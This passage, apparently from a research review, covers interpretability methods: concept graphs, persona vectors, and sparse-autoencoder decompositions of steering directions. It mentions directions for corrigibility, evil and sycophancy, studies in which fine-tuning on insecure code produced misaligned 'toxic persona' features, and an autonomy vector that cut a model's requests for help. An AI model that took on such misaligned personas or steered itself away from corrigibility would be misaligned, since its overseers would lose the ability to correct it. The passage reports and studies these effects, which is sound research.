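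After the model writes 8,192 short outputs, the program merges near-identical spellings and draws a link from each concept to the one listed after it. The size of the graph depends heavily on the model. Qwen2.5 7B produced 384 legal concepts with 988 links, while Llama 3.1 8B produced 5,259 concepts. A link records only the order of the list, so it might join a whole to its part, two rivals or two chapters of the same textbook.

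Hong and You checked legal concepts from 21 models against a database of US court documents and did not find 27.8% of the concepts. They call these hallucinations, though a few are formatting errors such as "tortsnegligence". Finding a term in the database shows only that lawyers have used it, not that the model links it to the right things.

The graphs were not very repeatable. The researchers measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of shared concepts by the total number of distinct concepts in the two runs. The average overlap was 0.32 with their even sampling and 0.27 with ordinary sampling. Two lists of 100 concepts would share about 48 concepts at the first level and 43 at the second. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing what it asked for, the overlap fell to 0.22, or about 36 shared concepts. They therefore treat a graph as a property of the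 model, the prompt and the sampling method. The same should apply to a graph drawn around a word like "justice", which they did not try.

### The model's associations or other people's words

Language models learn their associations from text, so what a model associates with a word will mostly match what people write about it. The difference matters when an answer repeats a familiar account of a word that doesn't match how the model uses the word or represents it internally. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that philosophers' long discussions of lying, consent and knowledge may account for some of the good definitions in their chains. A model trained on those discussions can reproduce their conclusions.

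A model's correct definition of a concept is weak evidence that it can apply the concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy, and then to apply them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would misclassify half, and failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to write or edit an example. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but if a model can define a concept correctly and still misapply it, researchers need to test both abilities.

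Similar doubts apply to questions about language itself. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared 21 open models' answers about grammar and likely words with the probabilities the models gave to text. They counted an answer as introspection only if it predicted the model's own probabilities better than it predicted those of another model with nearly identical knowledge. They warn against treating the answers as direct evidence of what a model has learned. One possible explanation, from *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), is that explicit judgments draw on something like factual knowledge, such as knowing a bread recipe, while generating text draws on a different kind of knowledge.

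The most direct evidence on word associations comes from *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026). They asked eight open models for five associations with each of 5,000 nouns, 126 times per noun. They treated two nouns as similar if the models gave similar answers for them, then compared these similarities with those between the models' activations for the same nouns.

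The correlation averaged only 0.18. Similarities from FastText, an older word-embedding method, did slightly better at 0.20, although FastText contains no information about the model being studied. Asking the models to choose related words from a list raised the figure to 0.43. The average of the other models' activations reached 0.74, so most of what the free associations could have revealed was common to all the models. When the researchers already had the similarities from FastText and another older model, along with the other models' activations, adding the free associations improved their predictions by almost nothing.

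Open answers did worse than choices from a list, and the gap was largest for abstract nouns. It was about 0.30 for words about thought, feelings and attributes, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for words about food, plants and animals.

A low correlation does not necessarily mean that the answers misrepresent the model. Suppose the associations for "justice" are law, court and judge, while those for "fairness" are equality, sharing and rules. The two lists share no words, so the method gives the pair a similarity of zero, however close the concepts are inside the model. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to this scattering of answers. Compressing the answers into fewer dimensions, which can bring related words together, improved the match. Their study therefore shows that free association is a noisy way to recover internal similarities, but not that a model has separate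 sets of associations for answering and thinking.

*The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) found only moderate overlap between people's and models' associations with emotional words. The models' answers were more predictable than people's and tended to amplify a word's emotional charge. This is compatible with the shortage of internal states that *The Grounding Gap* found in models' answers, because an answer can be emotionally charged without naming a feeling, such as "death" in answer to "war".

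The wording of a question can also change the activations that researchers compare with a model's answers. The match between a noun's activations and free associations was 0.14 when Schiekiera and colleagues took the activations from ordinary sentences, and 0.20 when they took them from the prompts used for the association tasks. The association prompts may therefore bring out some of the associations that researchers want to measure.

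A small forum study suggests that this matters more for abstract words. An independent researcher used Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model by current standards, to compare the SAE features that fired on ten abstract words or phrases, such as "privacy" and "censorship", with those that fired on ten concrete ones, such as "limestone" and "volcano". The researcher tested the words in five sentence frames, then alone, and finally in sentences from Wikipedia.

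Abstract and concrete words activated largely different features in every setting. By the measure that Hong and You used, the overlap between their features was 0.06 to 0.24 in the sentence frames, 0.15 for words alone and 0.33 in the Wikipedia text. The features that favoured abstract words were much less stable across the frames. Only 18 features favoured abstract words in at least four of the five frames, while 57 favoured concrete words. In all five frames, 4 features favoured abstract words and 33 favoured concrete ones.

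One interpretation is that a model's features for "limestone" depend mostly on the word, while those for "privacy" depend heavily on the sentence around it. There would then be no single list of associations with "privacy" that the model's answers could reflect. A simpler explanation is the choice of words. Several of the concrete words concern rocks and would share features in any sentence, while the abstract words cover more varied topics. About 30% of the stable features also seemed to follow accidental patterns in the word list, including one that apparently fired on the letter m.

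The study did not switch any features off, so it can't show whether the model relies on them when it answers a question about a word. Testing that requires an intervention, such as deriving a direction from a model's answers about a trait and adding it to the model's activations.

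## From answers about a trait to a direction and its parts

To find a direction for a trait, researchers have a model answer the same questions twice, once while showing the trait and once while showing its opposite. They then subtract the average activation on the second set of answers from the average on the first. A team led by Runjin Chen introduced these directions in 2025 and called them persona vectors. A persona vector lies in the same space as the decoder directions of an SAE, so it should be possible to break the vector for "evil" or "empathy" into a combination of SAE features.

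### Building a persona vector

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) followed the procedure with Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, for traits such as empathy, formality and toxicity. For each trait, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of instructions. One empathy instruction asked for compassion and active listening, while its counterpart asked for detachment and a focus on facts. Claude also wrote 40 questions to bring out the trait, such as how to support a close friend who had just lost their job. Llama answered every question under every instruction, which gave 400 answers for each trait.

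A model doesn't always follow such instructions, so GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. The team kept an answer to a positive instruction only if it scored above 50, and an answer to a negative one only if it scored below 50. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in each group. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

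$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Suppose activations had only three entries, and the averages were (5, 3, 1) for the empathic answers and (5, 1, 2) for the detached ones. The persona vector would be (0, 2, −1). The first entry is 0 because both groups have the same average there, and the last is negative because the detached answers have the higher average. Both effects make the vector harder for an SAE to decompose.

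### What went into the "evil" direction

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) built persona vectors for evil and three other traits at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. At these stages the model could only continue text, so it would not have reliably followed instructions to behave badly. The team described a character, Alex, who intends to cause harm, and gave the model situations to continue, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. They combined 20 situations with five phrasings of the description.

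They then used GPT-4o to sort the evil answers by the four roots of evil proposed by the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, attacks on people who threaten one's self-image, harm justified by ideals, and harm for pleasure (sadism). Answers involving threatened self-image or ideals were rare throughout training, while sadism became more common early on. The team thinks the choice of situations partly explains which kinds were rare.

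This matters because the direction is an average. If each answer expressed exactly one kind of evil, the vector would be

$$v = \sum_k s_k\,(\bar{h}_k - \bar{h}^{-})$$

where sₖ is the share of answers of kind k and h̄ₖ is their average activation. A kind that made up 5% of the answers would get a weight of only 0.05. A found wallet invites selfishness more readily than idealism, so an "evil" direction built from such situations would contain little idealism even if the model represents it well.

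The method used to elicit evil had less effect on steering. The team built more vectors from dialogues and short narratives, then tested each vector on all three kinds of text. Without steering, the model averaged about 2 out of 100 for evil. The vectors raised this by 10 to 13 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant in eight of the nine combinations of vector and text type.

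But successful steering is weak evidence of which parts a vector contains. The earliest vectors the team could extract, after 0.22% of training, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one, so about 9% of the final vector's squared length lay along each of them. Early vectors could still steer the finished model, although later ones worked better.

### Many traits and few axes

Comparing the vectors of many traits shows how much they have in common. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) derives directions for 385 pairs of opposite traits, such as warm and cold, from texts describing how people behave. In a PCA of these directions, two axes held 59% of the variance, while the third held less than 10%. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also applies PCA to persona vectors for 240 traits. A position on two axes describes much of what separates one trait from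 another. This decomposition is coarse, though, because traits at the same position can still differ in ways the axes leave out.

Traits can also overlap in their effects when their directions don't overlap at all. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built directions for five traits of AI agents in a Qwen 3.5 model. For each trait, a regression learned to distinguish prompts that encourage it from prompts that discourage it, using the strengths of SAE features. Adding up the decoder directions, each multiplied by its regression weight, gave the steering vector:

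$$v = \sum_i w_i\, d_i$$

A vector built this way is already decomposed into features, because each weight is the amount of one feature in the vector. The weights can be negative.

In 50 simulated tasks, the autonomy vector cut the model's requests for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The remaining vectors also mostly changed whether the model acted alone or asked the user. The vectors for eagerness to use tools and for risk-taking came from the same layer and were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.017, and the regressions used to find them were equally accurate. But strong steering with the tool-use vector tripled the number of tool calls, while the risk-taking vector only suppressed the model's activity. A direction can therefore predict a trait well without producing that trait when used for steering.

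### Why an SAE misreads the direction

Feeding a persona vector to an SAE trained on the model's activations can give an almost meaningless result, even though it is the obvious way to find the vector's parts. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed this in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, using a direction for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They built the direction in Gemma 2 2B from 340 pairs of multiple-choice answers and decomposed it with one of Google's published SAEs.

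They compared the SAE's output for the corrigibility vector with its output for a vector of zeros, which has no parts. Four of the five strongest features were the same in both cases. The top feature had a strength of 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for the zeros, so only about 6 of the 95 came from the corrigibility vector.

The cause is the constant that the encoder adds to each feature. For example, an SAE might have a feature with encoder weights (−1, 0, 0) and a constant of 5. Every ordinary activation has a 5 in its first entry, so the feature's strength is −5 + 5 = 0 and it stays off. The persona vector (0, 2, −1) has a 0 there because subtraction removed the 5, so the feature fires at strength 5. Making the vector longer doesn't help, because its first entry stays 0. Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma, where ordinary activations point strongly away from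 the top feature and the feature's constant compensates for this.

Negative parts cause another error. If the corrigible answers contain a feature a and the incorrigible ones a feature b, the vector is a − b, but an SAE cannot give a feature a negative strength. Mayne and colleagues found that, of all features that fired on either kind of answer, 51.2% fired more strongly on the incorrigible answers. The SAE treats these features as irrelevant to the vector.

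The SAE can also replace a negative contribution with a misleading feature. Feature 14004 fired strongly on the incorrigible answers and hardly at all on the corrigible ones, so its true contribution was negative. The SAE set it to zero and instead activated feature 3517, which rarely fired on either kind of answer but points in nearly the opposite direction to feature 14004 (cosine similarity −0.82). A researcher reading the output would conclude that corrigibility includes whatever feature 3517 represents.

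These errors may explain some odd earlier results that Mayne and colleagues review. In GPT-2 XL, some of the features an SAE found in a steering vector seemed unrelated to the target behaviour, and removing them sometimes improved the steering. In another study, steering vectors rebuilt by an SAE were much worse than the originals at making a model translate from English to Spanish.

### Encoding before subtracting

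Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on the activations for each answer and subtracting the feature strengths afterwards. The SAE then receives only the kind of input it was trained on, and a difference in strengths can be negative. But the SAE's reconstruction errors enter twice, once for each answer.

*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) does much the same for personality traits in a version of Llama 8B. It ranks SAE features by how much their strength differs between positive and negative examples, and keeps both the features that raise a trait and the ones that suppress it.

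The same idea works for comparing two versions of a model. An earlier study found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares SAE features before and after this kind of training and identifies several that represent misaligned personas, including a "toxic persona". These features are plausible parts of something like evil, but they come from comparing two versions of a model, whereas a persona vector comes from one model playing two roles.

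Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tried to remove noise from a direction. They kept the k features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, set the others to zero, rebuilt the activations and computed the direction again. If the removed features were noise, the new direction should steer the model better.

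They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with six concepts, including sycophancy and corrigibility, and 50 prompts for each. The score is the increase in the share of answers that show the intended behaviour. The table shows the published scores averaged over the six concepts.

| Way of finding the direction | Original | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
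| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

Denoising helped the difference in means slightly at three of the four settings and hurt the linear probe at all four. The team reports more favourable results because it compares the original with the best setting for each concept. With 50 prompts, each answer counts for two percentage points, so choosing the best of four settings can produce a gain by chance.

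The method also adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back to the cleaned activations. The denoised direction therefore still contains whatever the SAE failed to capture, so the k features are not a full list of its parts.

### Fitting the decoder directions

A further option is to ignore the encoder and search for a few decoder directions that add up to the vector:

$$v \approx \sum_i c_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with few nonzero } c_i$$

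This method doesn't use the encoder's constants, so the vector of zeros gets no features. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tried it on LLaVA-Next, a model that answers questions about images. They built 50 steering vectors from random pairs of image categories. Adding one makes the model describe a picture as if it belonged to another category. For example, when they steered a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic.

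They then searched for coefficients that made the combination point in nearly the same direction as the vector while using as few features as possible. Combinations of only 20 features, from a dictionary of about 32,000, kept most of the steering effect. Using single neurons as the dictionary worked less well. Image categories are much more concrete than traits, however, so corrigibility might need more features or might not decompose as well.

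Allowing negative coefficients can make the reconstruction more accurate. If the vector were exactly the reverse of feature 14004, a coefficient of −1 would rebuild it perfectly. A search restricted to positive coefficients could use feature 3517 instead, but the reconstruction would miss 1 − 0.82², or about a third, of the vector's squared length. Mayne and colleagues note that even with negative coefficients, the result is ambiguous when two features point in nearly opposite directions, because less of one looks much like more of the other. Deciding between them requires checking which feature fired on the answers.

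### Training an SAE on the differences

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, avoided the mismatch by training a new SAE on differences between activations. They used two data sets, one contrasting answers to biomedical research questions with answers to general instructions, and the other contrasting unsafe answers with safe ones. They sampled 8,192 questions with answers from each source and ran them through Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, recording activations halfway and three-quarters of the way through each model.

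A single trait gives only one difference of averages, which is far too little data to train an SAE. So the team paired each token's activation from the positive set with the most similar activation in a batch from the negative set and subtracted the two. A "the" in a medical answer will probably be paired with a "the" in an ordinary one, so the subtraction leaves mostly the effect of the context.

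The SAE had just 16 features, with four active on average, and no constant offset in the decoder:

$$v_i \approx \sum_{k=1}^{16} f_k(v_i)\, u_k, \qquad f_k \ge 0$$

An ordinary SAE's offset can absorb the average of its training data. Here that average is close to the trait's direction, so an offset would have hidden the direction the team wanted to decompose. Feature strengths still can't be negative, but that matters less because the SAE can learn the reverse of a feature as a separate direction. This is useful for the unsafe answers, because the overall "unsafe" direction turned out to include a part for declining requests.

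The team named the 16 directions by steering the model with each one and having GPT-5.4 compare the results with normal answers. Language models then removed directions that had no clear effect, did not concern the topic of the data, or duplicated others. For the medical data in Qwen's later layer, four directions remained, which concerned cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies, and diseases and their complications.

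The main test measures how consistent a direction's effect is. The team steered the model on 128 everyday instructions, and a judge named the most prominent new concept in each answer. Consistency is the average similarity between these names. With the overall medical direction, the names ranged from immune signalling to heavy traffic, while with the cell-signalling direction, most were related to cell signalling.

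The team also replaced the SAE with two simpler sources of directions and kept the rest of the procedure. One was singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the perpendicular directions that capture most of the data's squared length. The other was a set of 16 paired differences chosen at random. The table summarizes the published results for two data sets, two models and two layers.

| Source of directions | Average consistency | Directions that survived filtering |
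|---|---|---|
| Overall difference in means | 0.23 | – |
| SAE | 0.40 | 36 |
| SVD | 0.41 | 29 |
| Random paired differences | 0.30 | 13 |

On average, the SAE's parts were narrower than the overall direction in seven of the eight settings. But SVD did as well on consistency, and even the random differences did better than the overall direction in most settings, because the filter selects directions with reliable effects. The SAE's clearest advantage is that more of its directions passed the filter. Many of the SVD directions for the unsafe data also had little to do with unsafe content.

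As with the meta-SAE, the number of features determines how fine the parts are. In the one setting where Hiramatsu and colleagues varied it, 16 features gave seven usable directions and 128 gave 33. At 64 features, one part still covered breaking into computer systems, but malware, software vulnerabilities and attacks that overload websites also had their own parts. SVD gained only a few directions as the number grew. With a second random seed, they found broadly similar themes but different numbers of parts, and they do not claim that their decomposition is the only correct one.

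They also ran the original trait directions, scaled to the usual length, through the trained SAEs. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, so they lost about 8% of the squared length. But each used 9 to 14 of the 16 features. A trait direction averaged over thousands of different tokens contains a little of almost everything in the data, so it may have no sparse decomposition even when each of the differences it averages does.

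### The parts of moral concepts

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to morality. Moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The team collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, plus a set in which someone only breaks a social convention. They used the model's activations as it read these scenarios, rather than its answers. To get a direction for care, they subtracted the average activation on the conventional scenarios from the average on the care scenarios.

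To check the directions, they took Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern and measured how far the posts' activations pointed along each one. In all seven models tested before instruction tuning, posts about a foundation scored higher on its direction than other posts. The difference was statistically significant for all five foundations, but the weakest cases were only slightly better than chance.

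To decompose a moral direction, the team ranked SAE features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions to it. GPT-5.1 described the top features based on the web pages that activated them most. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features for care formed two groups, one for physical suffering and one for emotional distress.

This ranking doesn't use the encoder, so it avoids the problem with the vector of zeros. But it is not a decomposition in the usual sense, because the top features need not add up to the direction and two near-duplicates can both rank highly. Features that the direction contains in negative amounts also never appear among the most similar ones. For example, the direction for care might contain a negative amount of a feature for cruelty or indifference.

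Yu and colleagues then tested whether the top ten features could replace the whole direction in steering. They steered four models and measured how the answers to a moral questionnaire changed. At the same relative steering strength, the sum of the ten features changed the answers more than the full direction did in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation.

The team chose the features for their similarity to the direction, so some effect was to be expected. If ten perpendicular features each have a similarity of 0.2 to the direction, their sum has a similarity of about 0.63. The larger effect is harder to explain this way and suggests that the full direction contains material that doesn't help. This result doesn't show that physical suffering and emotional distress are separate parts of the model's concept of care. To show that, the team would have had to steer with each group alone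 and check that the answers changed in different ways.

### What "recursive" means in a recursive feature machine

The name of one recent method suggests repeated splitting, but the method does something else. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use recursive feature machines to find a direction for a concept that a researcher has already named. They start from prompts labelled 1 if they involve the concept and 0 if they don't, and train a predictor of the label from the activations. For a new activation, the predictor gives more weight to nearby training examples, where the distance between activations x and z is

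$$\sqrt{(x - z)^{\top} M\, (x - z)}$$

The matrix M says how much each direction counts towards the distance. At first all directions count equally. After fitting the predictor f, the method measures how its output would change if each training activation xᵢ moved slightly, and builds a new M from these gradients:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

Suppose activations have two entries and the gradients at two training examples are (2, 0) and (1, 0). The new M has 2.5 in its top-left entry and 0 elsewhere, so the next predictor ignores the second activation entry when it compares activations. The method is called recursive because it repeats this cycle of fitting, measuring and refitting, not because it divides the concept into narrower ones. At the end, it takes the direction along which M is largest as the concept's direction, and adding that direction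 to the activations steers the model.

The same four researchers published the work in *Science* in 2026, applying it to 512 concepts. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, these included fears, moods, kinds of expert, favourite places and personas. For "conspiracy theorist", the training data would be 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated to them. When the researchers strengthened this concept in a model, it explained the Blue Marble photograph of Earth as a conspiracy theorist would.

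Refitting added little accuracy on one benchmark in the earlier paper. The method detected false statements with 93.8% accuracy using Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 65.2% when GPT-4o judged the text directly, but the same set-up with ordinary logistic regression reached 93.5%. With only the best single layer, logistic regression was more accurate than the method, at 92.8% against 91.6%. Most of the gain over GPT-4o came from reading activations, and some came from combining layers.

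The next-largest directions in the matrix M also affect the prediction, so a concept can occupy several dimensions, as days of the week do in some models. A researcher could examine these directions as candidate parts, but the mathematics forces them to be perpendicular to one another, and nothing in the training encourages each to have its own meaning.
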